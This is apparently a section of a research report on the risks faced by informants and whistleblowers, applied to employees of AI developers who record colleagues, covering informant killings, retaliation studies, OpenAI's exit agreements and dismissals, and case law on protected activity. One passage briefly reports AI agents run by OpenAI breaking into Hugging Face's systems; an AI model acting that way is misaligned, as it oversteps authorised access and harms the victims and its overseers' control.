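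Lance Block, the lawyer who represented her family and lobbied for the law, told NPR that legislators had passed a "very watered-down version". The original bill banned the use of anyone under 18. The final version lets each agency decide how senior an officer must be to approve using a minor. Block said that police groups had fought the bill, and that the president of one sheriffs' association had predicted it would end law enforcement.

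The law is also hard for an informant to enforce, because it states that its provisions do not give informants any right or entitlement. New rules will not help much if officers ignore them, and the Florida Senate's *Bill Analysis and Fiscal Impact Statement* (2009) reports that the Tallahassee police department's internal affairs unit found violations of the department's own procedures on informants.

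Rachel's Law would probably not protect an honest employee, because it defines a confidential informant as someone who wants to avoid arrest or prosecution, or to reduce a punishment. The Florida Senate's analysts noted that this seems to leave out people who cooperate without facing charges. Florida's First District Court of Appeal applied the definition in *Jamie Laiquan Frazier v. State of Florida* (2025). A man convicted of trafficking fentanyl objected that deputies had relied on someone their office had not listed as an informant, and the court answered that this person did not meet the definition.

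Alexandra Natapoff, a Harvard law professor who studies informants, told The Intercept that more than half the states had considered or passed some reform.

### LeBron Gaither, exposed and sent back

LeBron Gaither, a 17-year-old high school student in Kentucky, faced assault charges over an altercation with a school administrator. The state police offered to help him if he became an informant. Soon after his 18th birthday, he began buying drugs from suspects while wearing a hidden recorder, and he earned more than $3,100 over about six months. Venters (2014) described what happened next in the Kentucky Supreme Court's opinion in *Gaither v. Justice & Public Safety Cabinet*.

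In July 1996 a detective took Gaither to testify before grand juries in two neighbouring counties. This was unusual, since a police officer could have summarised his evidence without naming him. But prosecutors wanted Gaither under oath in case someone later pressured him into changing his story, because they could then threaten him with a perjury charge. Officers escorted him openly through courthouse corridors crowded with defendants. A member of the second grand jury knew one of the suspects, Jason Noel, and told him who had testified.

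The next day, detectives sent Gaither to buy drugs from Noel. They planned to listen through a transmitter and arrest Noel as soon as he handed over the drugs. They told Gaither not to get into Noel's car, gave him a phrase to use if he was in danger, and promised to step in if things went wrong.

Gaither got into the car, and Noel drove off. The detectives had not heard the phrase, so they followed the car instead of stopping it. Noel parked at a house and went inside, leaving Gaither in the car, and the detectives held back again. When the car left, they lost sight of it and lost the radio signal. They searched on their own for some time before asking other police for help. By the time officers stopped Noel that night, he had taken Gaither to another county, where Gaither was tortured and killed.

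Gaither's brother Shawn said the danger phrase was "I wish my brother was here". Police said they never heard it. Gaither may have said it after he was out of range.

The Intercept's recordings of the murder trial show that the transmitter, which the police had hidden in a fake pager, also attracted attention. One of Noel's companions testified that he had thought the pager looked funny and asked to see it. But Noel already knew about Gaither from the grand juror, so a better disguise would probably not have saved Gaither.

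Gaither's family spent years trying to hold the police responsible. The state is normally immune from lawsuits, but Kentucky allowed negligence claims over "ministerial" acts, where an official only has to follow a fixed rule, though not over decisions that call for judgement. The Kentucky Supreme Court ruled that deciding to have Gaither testify and deciding whether to stop Noel's car were both matters of judgement, so the state did not have to pay for either.

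Sending Gaither back to Noel was different because experienced investigators and prosecutors had testified that police never reuse a "burned" informant, meaning one whose identity is out. The court treated this as a fixed rule, even though nobody had written it down. It also rejected the state's argument that the police had no duty to protect Gaither. The court noted that, under that argument, the detectives could have sent him to meet Noel and then gone home.

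The court set the award at about $149,000, based on an earlier finding that the police were 30% to blame, Noel 50%, the grand juror 15% and Gaither himself 5%. A third appeal concerned interest on this money. The Intercept reported that the family received about $300,000, more than 20 years after the killing, and that the officers were never punished.

### Leaks by officials

An informant's safety also depends on everyone in the agency who knows their name. Shelly Hilliard, a 19-year-old in Detroit, agreed to set up a drug dealer after police caught her with marijuana. Officers seized the dealer's cash, and he later murdered her. Stillman said on NPR that a woman who had been present testified that the police had told the dealer who set him up.

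In 1984 John McIntyre, a fisherman in Massachusetts, told investigators about a ship that had carried guns to the Irish Republican Army. An FBI agent, John Connolly, was secretly helping the Boston gangster James "Whitey" Bulger, who had been involved in the shipment. Bulger's partner testified that Connolly warned Bulger that one of two men from the ship was cooperating. Even without a name, that was enough for Bulger's gang to suspect McIntyre, and they questioned and killed him. In *McIntyre v. United States* (2008), a federal appeals court upheld an award of about $3.1 million against the government.

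### The Federal Judicial Center survey

The largest attempt to count such harm is by Williams, Stienstra and Astrada (2016), in *Survey of Harm to Cooperators*. They work on research for the federal courts, and three committees of judges had asked for the study. They surveyed:

- federal district judges
- federal prosecutors' offices
- federal defenders, and representatives of the private lawyers whom courts appoint for defendants who cannot pay
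- the heads of probation and pretrial services offices.

Survey respondents reported at least 571 instances of harm to defendants and witnesses over the previous three years. The true number was probably higher, because the survey limited how many cases each respondent could describe, and judges and lawyers never hear about many threats.

The type of harm respondents reported most often was threats of physical harm to cooperators or to their friends and family. Defendants were most at risk in custody, while witnesses were either in pretrial detention or free when someone harmed or threatened them. Respondents also said that fear had made both groups less willing to help the government.

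Court documents and hearings often exposed informants. When a defendant cooperates, prosecutors may file a motion asking for a shorter sentence, and anyone who sees it can work out why. Sealing the motion may not help, because a gap in the public file can be just as revealing. Prisoners sometimes demand that new arrivals show their court papers to prove they did not inform on anyone. In June 2016 a committee of federal judges recommended adding a sealed section to every defendant's file, so that its presence would not show who had cooperated.

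An employee cannot use the survey to estimate how dangerous it is to wear a wire. It covers cooperators of every kind, including defendants who testified against their partners and witnesses who never recorded anyone, and its main total does not separate out people who wore wires. The total is also not a rate, because the survey did not count cooperators who came to no harm. If 10,000 people had cooperated during those three years, 571 instances would mean roughly one for every 18 people, compared with one for every 88 if 50,000 had cooperated.

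The best national data seem to be about a decade old, since the Federal Judicial Center's *Cooperators* page still lists only the 2016 report.

### What applies to employees of AI developers

Most of the violence in these cases came from career criminals who wanted to silence or punish an informant. Executives at an AI company would normally respond through lawyers. Nobody is known to have physically attacked Whitacre, Mosbaugh or Segarra over their recordings, even though Whitacre helped send two executives to prison.

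Suchir Balaji, a former OpenAI researcher who had publicly accused the company of breaking copyright law, died in San Francisco in November 2024. The city's medical examiner ruled his death a suicide. His family disputes the ruling, and some people have suspected violence. Balaji is not known to have recorded his colleagues.

The ways of being exposed apply to office workers much more than the violence does.

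| Route to exposure | Documented case | At an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Someone finds the device | Hoffman, probably | Possible. OpenAI's security team found a hidden recorder in a conference room in 2026. |
| Behaviour seems out of character | Hoffman, possibly | Possible, if an employee suddenly asks about work unrelated to her job |
| Court records or testimony | Gaither | Likely, if the recording leads to charges or a lawsuit |
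| An official leaks | McIntyre | Possible, especially if a regulator's staff know people at the company |
| Handlers reuse an exposed informant | Gaither | Possible, if the handler doesn't realise that colleagues suspect her |
| Monitoring fails | Hoffman and Gaither | Possible, but much less likely to lead to physical harm |

The small number of people in sensitive meetings may be the biggest problem. Suppose a company learns that someone recorded a meeting of 12 people. It has at most 12 suspects, and fewer once it rules out the executives embarrassed by the recording. If a second recording comes from another meeting and only two people attended both, the company has two suspects, and the innocent one may also be harmed.

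This risk remains even if the recording is kept private. If a regulator asks for the logs of a test run that only six people knew about, the company will wonder which of them told the regulator. The regulator could keep its source's name secret and still give her away, much as Connolly's tip gave away McIntyre.

Handlers may also owe an employee less protection than she expects. The duty the Kentucky court recognised applied while Gaither was working under the detectives' direct supervision. In an earlier case, *Collins v. Hudson* (2001), the same court rejected a claim over the killing of an informant several months after police accidentally disclosed his identity. He was no longer working under their supervision. An AI developer's employee could easily be in the same position, since her colleagues might not learn about a recording until a case begins a year later. These Kentucky decisions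 do not bind federal agencies, but federal law also protects the government from many claims over officials' judgement calls.

Informants may not be able to rely on a handler's promises unless they are in writing. A caller to the NPR programme said he had worn a wire after police caught him ordering medicines from Canada. He said that his evidence led to convictions and that local authorities made him many promises in front of his lawyer, but that he still received a seven-month prison sentence. An employee who faces no charges does not need leniency, but she might rely on similar promises that the agency will keep her name secret or support her if her employer finds out.

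An informant at an AI developer is most likely to be exposed through a lawsuit, which may be one she files herself. If she sues her employer over her dismissal, its lawyers can demand relevant recordings and question her about them under oath. Lying about them would be perjury, so someone who has kept her recordings secret for years may have to choose between disclosing them and dropping her case.

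## Retaliation against employees who report or record

Office workers who report or record wrongdoing mainly risk losing their jobs, and some never work in the same industry again. Several studies have followed employees who reported fraud, but nobody has measured whether recording makes the consequences worse. Only a few such cases are known at AI companies, and in most of them the companies and former employees disagree about what happened.

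### How retaliation unfolds

Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello (2010), in *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies*, interviewed 26 people who had accused drug companies of defrauding the US government. All had used the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of any money recovered. Twenty-two had worked for the company they accused. Some of the 26 wore recorders to meetings for investigators or taped phone calls with colleagues.

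The companies could usually guess who had reported them, because 18 of the 22 insiders had first complained to their superiors or through an internal process. Twelve said the company had dismissed their concerns and told them to follow instructions. Courts keep a new False Claims Act lawsuit secret while the government investigates, but this did little to protect insiders whose earlier complaints made them obvious suspects.

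Eighteen insiders said the company then put pressure on them, in one or more of these ways:

| Form of pressure | Insiders who reported it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation or worse duties | 7 | Harder doctors to visit, in more distant areas |
| Inducements | 4 | An offer of promotion in return for silence |
| Intimidation | 5 | A warning that the company would blame the employee for the wrongdoing |
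| Dismissal | 5 | Losing the job after raising concerns with superiors |
| Blacklisting | 5 | A new employer firing the person after a call from the old one |

An employer may also investigate the person who complained, sometimes with good reason, for instance if she has copied confidential files. But a search through several years of emails, expenses and downloads will often turn up a broken rule, especially at an AI developer with strict security policies. The company can then cite that violation as its reason for dismissing her.

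Employers can also cite poor performance to justify retaliation. Kesselheim and colleagues heard from employees whose new duties had made their sales targets impossible to meet. Others fell behind because they refused to take part in illegal marketing and sold less than colleagues who did. A researcher who insists on running every promised safety test could fall behind in the same way, and her manager could truthfully say that she was slow.

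The harm often continued after the job ended. The lawsuits took almost five years on average, and after they settled only two of the 22 insiders still worked in the drug industry. At least eight described devastating financial losses, including one who had to sell two houses and lost his retirement savings. Thirteen people had health problems that they blamed on stress. The four whistleblowers who had never worked for the accused company reported no such problems, and none changed jobs. This suggests that most of the damage came from the employer's power over the whistleblower's career, though four people are too few to be sure.

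Blacklisting could be worse in AI because only a handful of companies train the most advanced models, and their staff move between them and often know one another. If people already regard an employee as a leaker, she can lose her chance of a job at a rival company without her manager calling anyone there.

### Why motive is hard to prove

A manager who fires someone for reporting a problem is unlikely to put that reason in writing. He may not admit it to himself, since a colleague who keeps raising objections can easily seem difficult or disloyal. The employee therefore usually has to rely on circumstantial evidence. She might show that the dismissal came soon after her complaint, that the company forgave the same mistake in others, or that its explanation kept changing.

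The timing of a dismissal is the easiest evidence of retaliation to show, but it proves less than people tend to think. If a company dismisses 10% of its staff every year and 200 employees raise safety concerns, about five of them would lose their jobs within three months of doing so even without retaliation. If 12 lose their jobs in that time, retaliation probably explains about seven of the dismissals. Timing alone cannot show which seven, so the chance that the company retaliated against any one of the 12 is only about 58%.

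These numbers are invented, and they assume that people who raise concerns would otherwise lose their jobs as often as anyone else. Their actual rate could be lower or higher, because some are unusually careful workers and others were already on bad terms with their managers.

A comparison with colleagues would help more, but the company holds the disciplinary records. A small safety team may also have nobody who made a similar mistake but did not complain. The whistleblower law that applies determines how much the employee has to prove and how much the employer has to disprove.

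### How common retaliation is

The whistleblowers Kesselheim and colleagues interviewed were unusually successful. The government had joined all 17 of their cases, and the companies had settled. Each whistleblower received a share of the settlement, with a median of about $3 million after taxes and legal fees. The researchers thought people whose cases had failed probably had worse experiences on average.

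Drug and Device Law Blog (2010), written by lawyers who defend drug companies, objected that the researchers had not interviewed prosecutors, the companies or any unsuccessful whistleblowers, and that millions of dollars might have influenced the whistleblowers' answers. The lack of any company's account is a weakness, because some of the dismissals may have been justified. The lawyers also noted that Justice Department guidelines allow a larger reward when a lawsuit has badly harmed the person who filed it. The whistleblowers therefore had a financial reason to stress their suffering while their cases were open, but much less of one by the time they spoke to the researchers.

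In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied a broader sample of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They read roughly 800 news reports on each to find out who had exposed it. Employees had exposed 27 of the frauds, 10 of them anonymously. Of the 17 named employees, 14 said they had been fired, had resigned under pressure or had had their duties significantly changed. This is the source of the often-quoted claim that companies retaliate against 82% of whistleblowers.

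The researchers warned that their sample probably understates how much employees usually suffer for speaking up, since people who expect the worst consequences stay silent. Relying on news reports could have the opposite effect, because dismissals are more newsworthy than uneventful careers. They were also unsure whether some employees had been fired for raising the fraud internally or had exposed it to get back at an employer that had already fired them.

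Large rewards seem to persuade people to accept these risks. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where they can often seek rewards under the False Claims Act because the government pays many of the bills, but only 14% in other industries. An AI employee who exposes a misleading system card could not count on a similar reward, unless perhaps the developer had used the card to win a government contract.

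The largest study found less long-term damage. *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) examined False Claims Act lawsuits filed between 1994 and 2012 and traced up to 1,168 of the employees who brought them. In the lawsuits, more than a third of employees said the company had fired them, about 16% said they were harassed and 10% said they were threatened. Only 21% of the cases involved no retaliation. These are allegations by people who were suing, but the sample includes those who lost.

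The researchers then compared whistleblowers with colleagues of the same sex and a similar age who had held similar jobs at the same company. Up to ten years after suing, whistleblowers' annual incomes were about 7% to 9% lower, or $5,500 to $6,500. They were no more likely to go bankrupt, and the researchers found no meaningful difference in divorces. Six of the people in the drug-industry interviews had described divorces or other serious family conflict, but without a comparison group nobody can tell how many of those marriages would have failed anyway.

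The income figures are only a rough guide because they are based on the median income of the neighbourhood where each person lived. A whistleblower who lost half her salary but stayed in the same house would show no loss. Of 89 whistleblowers whose careers the researchers traced on a professional networking site, 52% had moved to a job at least as good as the one they left. But people whose careers had collapsed were probably less likely to keep a profile there.

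Dey and colleagues estimated that a whistleblower could expect a reward of about $140,000, enough to cover more than 20 years of the average income loss. This is an average over all lawsuits, but a few whistleblowers become rich while many get little or nothing.

General workplace surveys have found widely varying rates of retaliation. In the 2011 National Business Ethics Survey, as summarised by the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers, 22% of American workers who had reported misconduct said they had experienced retaliation. The survey covered all kinds of wrongdoing, including offences by junior colleagues that an employer might be glad to hear about, whereas the fraud studies covered accusations that could cost the company a lot of money. An employee who accuses an AI developer of lying about a dangerous model is in a position more like that of the accusers in the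 fraud studies.

The same survey suggests that fear of retaliation is about as widespread as retaliation. Of every 100 workers, 45 had seen misconduct and 29 had reported it. About six of those 29 said they had faced retaliation for reporting. About seven other workers had seen misconduct but kept quiet, and gave fear of retaliation as a reason.

The Ethics & Compliance Initiative, which took over the survey, reported a much higher retaliation rate of 79% among American employees for 2020. Employers are unlikely to have become that much more vindictive in nine years, so changes in the survey's questions or methods probably explain much of the increase.

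### Whether recording makes retaliation worse

None of these researchers separated people who recorded their colleagues from people who only reported them. Kesselheim and colleagues came closest by counting 14 insiders who actively helped investigators, but this group included people who only copied documents, and the article does not give their outcomes separately.

The published totals don't show whether the active helpers came under more pressure from the company than the other insiders. Four of the 22 insiders reported no pressure. If all four were among the 14 active helpers, 71% of the helpers and all eight of the other insiders came under pressure. If none of them were, all the helpers and half of the others did. Much of the pressure was a response to internal complaints, which many of the whistleblowers had made before they met an investigator.

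Court records could provide a better answer. A researcher could take the lawsuits that Dey and colleagues collected and compare what happened to employees in cases that mention recordings with what happened in cases that don't. But a simple comparison might mislead, because people often start recording when they already expect trouble. Mosbaugh, for example, began taping at the Vogtle nuclear plant after his manager had told him to conform or get out. Employees like him might lose their jobs more often than others even if the recording itself made no difference.

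### OpenAI's exit agreements

AI companies can also discourage criticism without firing anyone. In 2024, OpenAI was asking departing employees to promise never to disparage the company. People who refused risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned as part of their pay.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that year, refused to sign the agreement. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity he was risking at nearly $2 million. OpenAI backed down after the press reported on the agreements. Chief executive Sam Altman said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed by the provision.

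Altman's statement does not settle how much harm the agreements did. A threat to someone's savings can keep them quiet even if the company never carries it out, and nobody knows how many people signed and then said nothing. That June, Kokotajlo also signed an open letter about AI companies' incentives to avoid oversight, in which the signatories complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns".

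The exit agreements were much easier to expose than a retaliatory dismissal would be. Reporters could read the terms, so nobody needed to prove a manager's motive, and a secret recording would have added little.

### The safety executive and the three researchers

In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive. Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for stronger whistleblower laws, say she was fired within weeks of objecting to a risky product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The Wall Street Journal identified the product as an "adult mode". OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee and that her departure was unrelated to the concerns she had raised. She denies any discrimination.

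The timing fits retaliation, but it also fits a genuine complaint that a colleague happened to make in the same weeks. To tell which happened, an outsider would want to know when the colleague complained, who investigated, and whether the people who decided to dismiss the employee had opposed her in the argument about the launch.

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was running broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a software company. OpenAI later let researchers from two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records of the incident. Around 1 October, it fired three researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that all three had worked on safety or on making models follow human intentions, and that two had helped investigate the break-in.

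OpenAI said that the employees had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It told NPR that the violations were repeated and went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It also released an internal memo in which a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

The researchers called these reasons a pretext, and each gave a different account of what they had been told:

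- Balesni said that on his exit call, OpenAI accused him of "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He said he had never shared the company's intellectual property.
- Korbak was the technical contact for the outside investigation. He said that OpenAI told him it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing.
- Wang said that the reason given to her was opening an executive's email. She had once needed access to the inbox for her work, she said, and the IT department had failed to remove it when she asked.

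In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch and two co-authors (2026) added that Wang had opened the email by accident and reported it within minutes. They also pointed out that the dismissals came two days after OpenAI's president signed an accord at the White House in which AI companies promised to work with independent evaluators. Koch, who helps AI whistleblowers, also co-wrote the article about the safety executive, so the two articles are not independent.

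The accord makes the dismissals embarrassing for OpenAI, but it does not show that they were retaliation. A company can give an evaluator access to some records and still punish employees who share others. The most useful evidence in Balesni and Korbak's case would be their messages to METR and any instructions OpenAI had given them about what they could share. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

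Wang's case depends more on how OpenAI treats other employees. She accepts that she opened the email, so the company may well have had a real breach to act on. Its explanation would look much weaker if others who made a similar mistake and promptly reported it received only a warning.

OpenAI may have legitimate reasons for keeping the details private, such as protecting confidential information. But its remaining employees also have to guess why their colleagues were fired. The three fired employees warned in a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership that the dismissals were already discouraging their former colleagues. This could be true even if the dismissals were justified, because employees who don't know which conversation broke the rules may avoid all such conversations.

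### Whether 82% of AI workers stay quiet about safety

Later that October, Mousicos (2026) reported in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* that 82% of AI workers had kept safety concerns to themselves in internal meetings. This figure is unrelated to the 82% in the study of corporate fraud. It comes from a survey that Movchan Agency published on its own blog. Businesses often publish surveys like this to get press coverage, which gives them a reason to prefer striking results.

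The figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many people answered, how the agency found them and whom it counted as an AI worker. An engineer who trains models at OpenAI and a contractor who adds a chatbot to a shop's website might both qualify. Even a small survey could be informative if its respondents were typical, since a random sample of 100 people would give a margin of error of about eight percentage points. But people worried about safety may be more willing to answer questions about it. In the same survey, 72% of respondents said they would support a pause in AI capabilities, which may mean worried people were overrepresented.

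The headline is also narrower than the question, which asked whether respondents had ever stayed quiet about "a safety, capability, or accuracy" concern because speaking up felt professionally risky. The 82% would include someone who once decided not to mention an exaggerated sales demonstration. More than half of respondents (54%) said they had stayed quiet more than once.

The reasons they gave are plausible, whatever the true percentage. When asked why they had kept quiet, 42% cited fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% cited fear of losing equity. The same two risks appear in the drug-industry interviews and OpenAI's exit agreements.

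Managers may not notice this silence. HRreview's *Workers ‘staying silent’ over harmful AI errors for fear of retaliation* describes a survey of 2,400 executives and employees in which 90% of the executives believed staff were comfortable raising concerns about AI. The survey covers companies that use AI rather than develop it, so it can't confirm the Movchan figure.

If many AI workers do keep quiet in meetings, secret recordings of those meetings would be less informative. When nobody on a recording objects to a launch, it might be because nobody had doubts, or because everyone with doubts was afraid to voice them. An anonymous survey of the team, run by an outsider the staff trust, could be a better way to find out which.

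### How a recording can both prove retaliation and justify a dismissal

A recording can supply the direct evidence of motive that employees usually lack. If it captures a manager saying, "Get her off the project before she talks to the regulator," a court no longer has to infer his motive from the timing of her removal. A less explicit recording may still help by preserving the explanation the company gave at the time. If an employer mentions only leaks during the exit meeting, it will find it harder to argue later that the problem was poor performance.

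Balesni's and Korbak's accounts show why an employee might want a recording. Both describe what OpenAI told them in conversation, and Korbak says he received nothing in writing. A recording could show whether they have reported those conversations accurately, but not whether OpenAI had other reasons that nobody mentioned on the calls.

But the same recording may give the employer a reason for dismissal that is true and easy to prove. If the company bans secret recording, playing the file proves that the employee broke the rule. At an AI developer, a recording of a meeting about an unreleased model would also be sensitive information stored outside approved systems. OpenAI gave a similar reason for firing the three researchers, although nobody has accused them of recording anything.

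Secretly recording a private exit call is usually a crime in California, so an employee there would do better to ask for the company's reasons in writing. If the company refuses, she can email it a summary of the call the same day and invite corrections. A summary is weaker evidence than a recording, but it is lawful, and if the company does not object, it would have to explain why later.

If a company decided to fire an employee before it knew about her secret recordings, the recordings cannot have been the reason. They may still reduce any compensation she is awarded, as happened to Tatiana Stockman in the United Kingdom. If the company already knew about the recordings when it decided, it can argue that it would have fired anyone who recorded secretly. She could challenge this by showing that it had tolerated other people's secret recordings, or that it had started looking for a reason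 to dismiss her as soon as she complained.

Segarra's employer said it fired her over her performance, and her recordings could at least help the public judge that explanation. Mosbaugh's employer openly said it fired him for taping, so there was no hidden motive to uncover.

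## When whistleblower law protects the gathering of evidence

When an employee gives a regulator a secret recording, a whistleblower law may forbid her employer to punish her for the report but still allow it to fire her for making the recording. Lawyers call conduct that an employer may not punish "protected activity." Most American whistleblower laws have no detailed rules on what an employee may copy or record, so judges decide case by case. They developed their main tests in discrimination lawsuits over copied documents.

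### Niswander and Quinlan

Kathleen Niswander, a claims adjuster for an insurance company, joined a lawsuit accusing the company of paying women less than men. Her lawyers asked her to look for anything helpful. She had no documents about pay, but she sent them claim files containing policyholders' personal details, because the files reminded her of times she thought her supervisor had retaliated against her. The company fired her when it found out.

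The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit's *Niswander v. The Cincinnati Insurance Company* (2008) upheld the dismissal. The judges worried that too much protection would encourage employees to steal documents in case they needed them later, and that too little would give employers a lawful excuse for retaliation. They weighed six factors:

- how the employee obtained the documents
- who received them
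- what they contained, including how confidential they were and how relevant to her claim
- why she handed them over
- what the employer's privacy policy covered
- whether she could have preserved the evidence without breaking that policy.

Joyce Quinlan had more success in New Jersey. A human resources executive at the manufacturer Curtiss-Wright, she sued the company for sex discrimination after it passed her over for promotion. According to Mondaq's *New Jersey Supreme Court Reinstates Jury Verdict on Retaliation Claim for Employee*, she copied more than 1,800 confidential documents and sent them to her lawyers. Ogletree, an employers' law firm, notes that the company took no action at first. Curtiss-Wright fired her after her lawyers used one document, her boss's performance appraisal, while questioning him under oath.

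In *Quinlan v. Curtiss-Wright* (2010), the New Jersey Supreme Court restored the jury's verdict in Quinlan's favour. It held that the company could have fired her for copying the documents, but not for her lawyers' use of one of them, the appraisal, in her lawsuit. The court expanded the *Niswander* test to include the strength of the employee's reason for copying and the purpose of discrimination law. Proskauer's *New Jersey Supreme Court Leaves Employers With Little Protection* (2010) called the result "murky", which is as much a problem for employees as for employers.

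### How the factors apply to a recording

Courts are more lenient when an employee came across the material through her normal work. Wilentz's *What Can Employers Do About Document Theft* (2018) contrasts this with snooping around the office. In *O'Day v. McDonnell Douglas Helicopter* (1996), a man searched his supervisor's desk on the night he learned he would not be promoted, and he lost his case. In *Kempcke v. Monsanto* (1998), a manager found documents suggesting age discrimination on a computer the company had given him. An appeals court let his retaliation claim proceed even though he had refused to return them.

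An employee who records a meeting she was invited to is in a better legal position than one who talks her way into it, but *Niswander* could still weigh against her. Niswander kept the claim files at home for her job, and the judges gave her little credit for this because she had searched them for evidence. Secret recordings are made deliberately, so a strict court could apply the same reasoning to almost any of them.

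It also matters who receives the material. A lawyer or a government agency is usually the safest choice, whereas O'Day hurt his case by showing the papers to a colleague. *When Taking Health Information Is Protected Activity* compares two employees who took company material. One gave documents to the Internal Revenue Service and eventually won his case. The other took emails that she said would help a colleague's lawsuit, but she never gave them to the colleague's lawyer and lost her case.

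An employee also needs a good reason for keeping the material. Niswander's files did not show retaliation and only jogged her memory, so the court thought she should have taken notes instead. A recording is easier to justify when the exact words matter, for example if an executive tells staff to describe a failed test as a success. The justification is weaker if a regulator could demand company test logs that contain the same information.

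*Niswander* has no separate factor for how much an employee takes, but each irrelevant file makes the whole collection harder to defend. Recordings are especially vulnerable to this problem because they capture everyone in the room. An hour of audio might include two minutes about a safety test, along with discussion of a colleague's illness and the design of an unreleased model.

The court weighs all this against the employer's interest in confidentiality, which is unusually strong at an AI developer. A recording could reveal how the company protects its model weights or how someone got a model to help with a biological weapon. But not everything a company would prefer to hide is equally sensitive. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) points out that a safety procedure might be a trade secret even if the finding that a model is dangerous is not.

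Even an employee who would win under these tests could face prosecution. According to prosecutors, Ivonne Saavedra, a clerk for a New Jersey school board, took 367 confidential student records, including 69 original file copies, to support her lawsuit against the board. A grand jury indicted her for theft and official misconduct. She argued that *Quinlan* protected her, but the New Jersey Supreme Court held in *State v. Ivonne Saavedra* (2015) that it did not apply to criminal law. She could still tell a jury that she had honestly believed she had a right to the documents. The court noted that she could have requested documents through her lawsuit and, even before suing, asked a judge to order the board to preserve evidence.

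### Which way the rulings on recordings went

Employees who record have had the most legal success under federal safety laws. The US Labor Department's Administrative Review Board, which hears appeals under several of these laws, follows the Labor Secretary's decision that Allen Mosbaugh's recordings at the Vogtle nuclear plant were protected.

The U.S. Department of Labor's Administrative Review Board gave its fullest recent discussion of the issue in *Franchini v. Argonne National Laboratory* (2015). Felipe Franchini had told his managers and the Department of Energy about possible radiation contamination and other hazards at a federal research laboratory in Illinois. Since 2004 he had made about 50 recordings at work, 47 of them without the other speakers' consent. In June 2008 his managers demanded the recordings. Franchini said he put some in the internal mail and asked for more time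 to copy the rest, but the managers said they never received any. The laboratory fired him that October for insubordination.

Two administrative law judges in turn dismissed his complaint without a full hearing, and the board reversed both decisions. It said that recordings about safety would be protected if, as Franchini testified, he made them because he expected to take the problems outside the laboratory. He had told managers years earlier that he was taping, but they demanded the tapes only after he contacted the Department of Energy about radiation, and the laboratory had no written policy against recording. The board thought a judge could reasonably infer from these facts that the demand was a pretext. It sent the case back for a hearing, so this ruling did not establish that the laboratory had retaliated.

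Gibson Dunn (2013) describes an aviation employee, Benjamin, who had reported safety problems and tried to secretly record a meeting with management. His recorder malfunctioned noisily during the meeting, and the company fired him several days later. The board ruled that the failed attempt was protected because he was trying to gather information about safety.

But the board does not protect every recording. In *Hoffman v. NetJets Aviation* (2011), it upheld the dismissal of a private jet company employee's complaint, and it refused to reconsider that April, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *USDOL/OALJ Reporter* (2011). The board later explained in *Franchini* that Mosbaugh had recorded selectively to gather evidence of violations. It contrasted this with indiscriminate recording of unrelated subjects, such as a company's finances and business strategy, which gives the employer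 an independent reason to discipline the employee.

Employees have done worse in ordinary courts, especially under discrimination law:

- A hospital employee named Bodoy secretly recorded supervisors to get evidence for the federal agency that handles discrimination complaints. The recordings were illegal, and he first denied making them. Venable's *Workplace Labor Update* (1997) reports that the hospital lawfully fired him.
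- In Colorado, an employee named Spagnolia lost her retaliation claim after her employer fired her for breaking its ban on secret recording, according to Workforce Bulletin's *Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit Rules That Secretly Recording Co-Workers*. She had asked for time and space to express breast milk at work, Hollinshead (2024), in *Retaliation Claim Fails to Overcome Employer’s No-Recording Policy*, adds.
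- The Sixth Circuit ruled against an employee who had recorded lawfully and broken no company policy. SHRM's *Appeals Court OKs Termination Week After Employee’s Complaint* quotes the judges' view that an employer may fire someone "whose actions undermine the employer’s trust". In what appears to be the same case, The Employer Handbook's *Burned by the Tape* describes an employee who had raised concerns about residents' care and recorded closed-door meetings of directors.

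Labour law is a partial exception. A federal appeals court upheld a labour board ruling that a Hawaii newspaper had acted illegally by firing a union steward who secretly recorded a supervisor. The steward thought the supervisor was about to question a co-worker without allowing her a witness, and he had consulted other employees before recording, according to Winston & Strawn's *D.C. Circuit Says Firing Employee Who Secretly Records Meeting is an Unfair* (2012). The board had relied partly on the newspaper having no rule against recording, according to JD Supra.

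The rules on proof may explain some of the difference. Under the nuclear law that covered Mosbaugh and Franchini, the employee has to show that protected activity contributed to the dismissal. The employer then needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the employee anyway. In *Niswander*, by contrast, the company benefited because the manager who fired Niswander honestly believed she had broken its privacy policy. The chances of an employee at an AI developer could therefore depend as much on which law covers her report as on how carefully she recorded.

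### When the employer discovers the recording later

An employer may learn about a recording only after it has fired the person who made it. The Supreme Court dealt with this problem in *McKennon v. Nashville Banner Publishing* (1995). Christine McKennon, a 62-year-old secretary, sued a newspaper company for age discrimination after losing her job. When the company's lawyers questioned her under oath, she admitted that she had copied confidential financial documents for "insurance" and "protection".

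The company said it would have fired her for this, and lower courts threw out her case. The Supreme Court revived it because an employer cannot have acted on something it did not know. But the justices said that evidence discovered later, known as after-acquired evidence, should normally limit what the employee can recover. She usually cannot get her job back or receive pay for future years, and her back pay stops on the day the employer discovered the misconduct. For these limits to apply, the employer must prove that the misconduct was so serious that it would actually have fired her for that alone.

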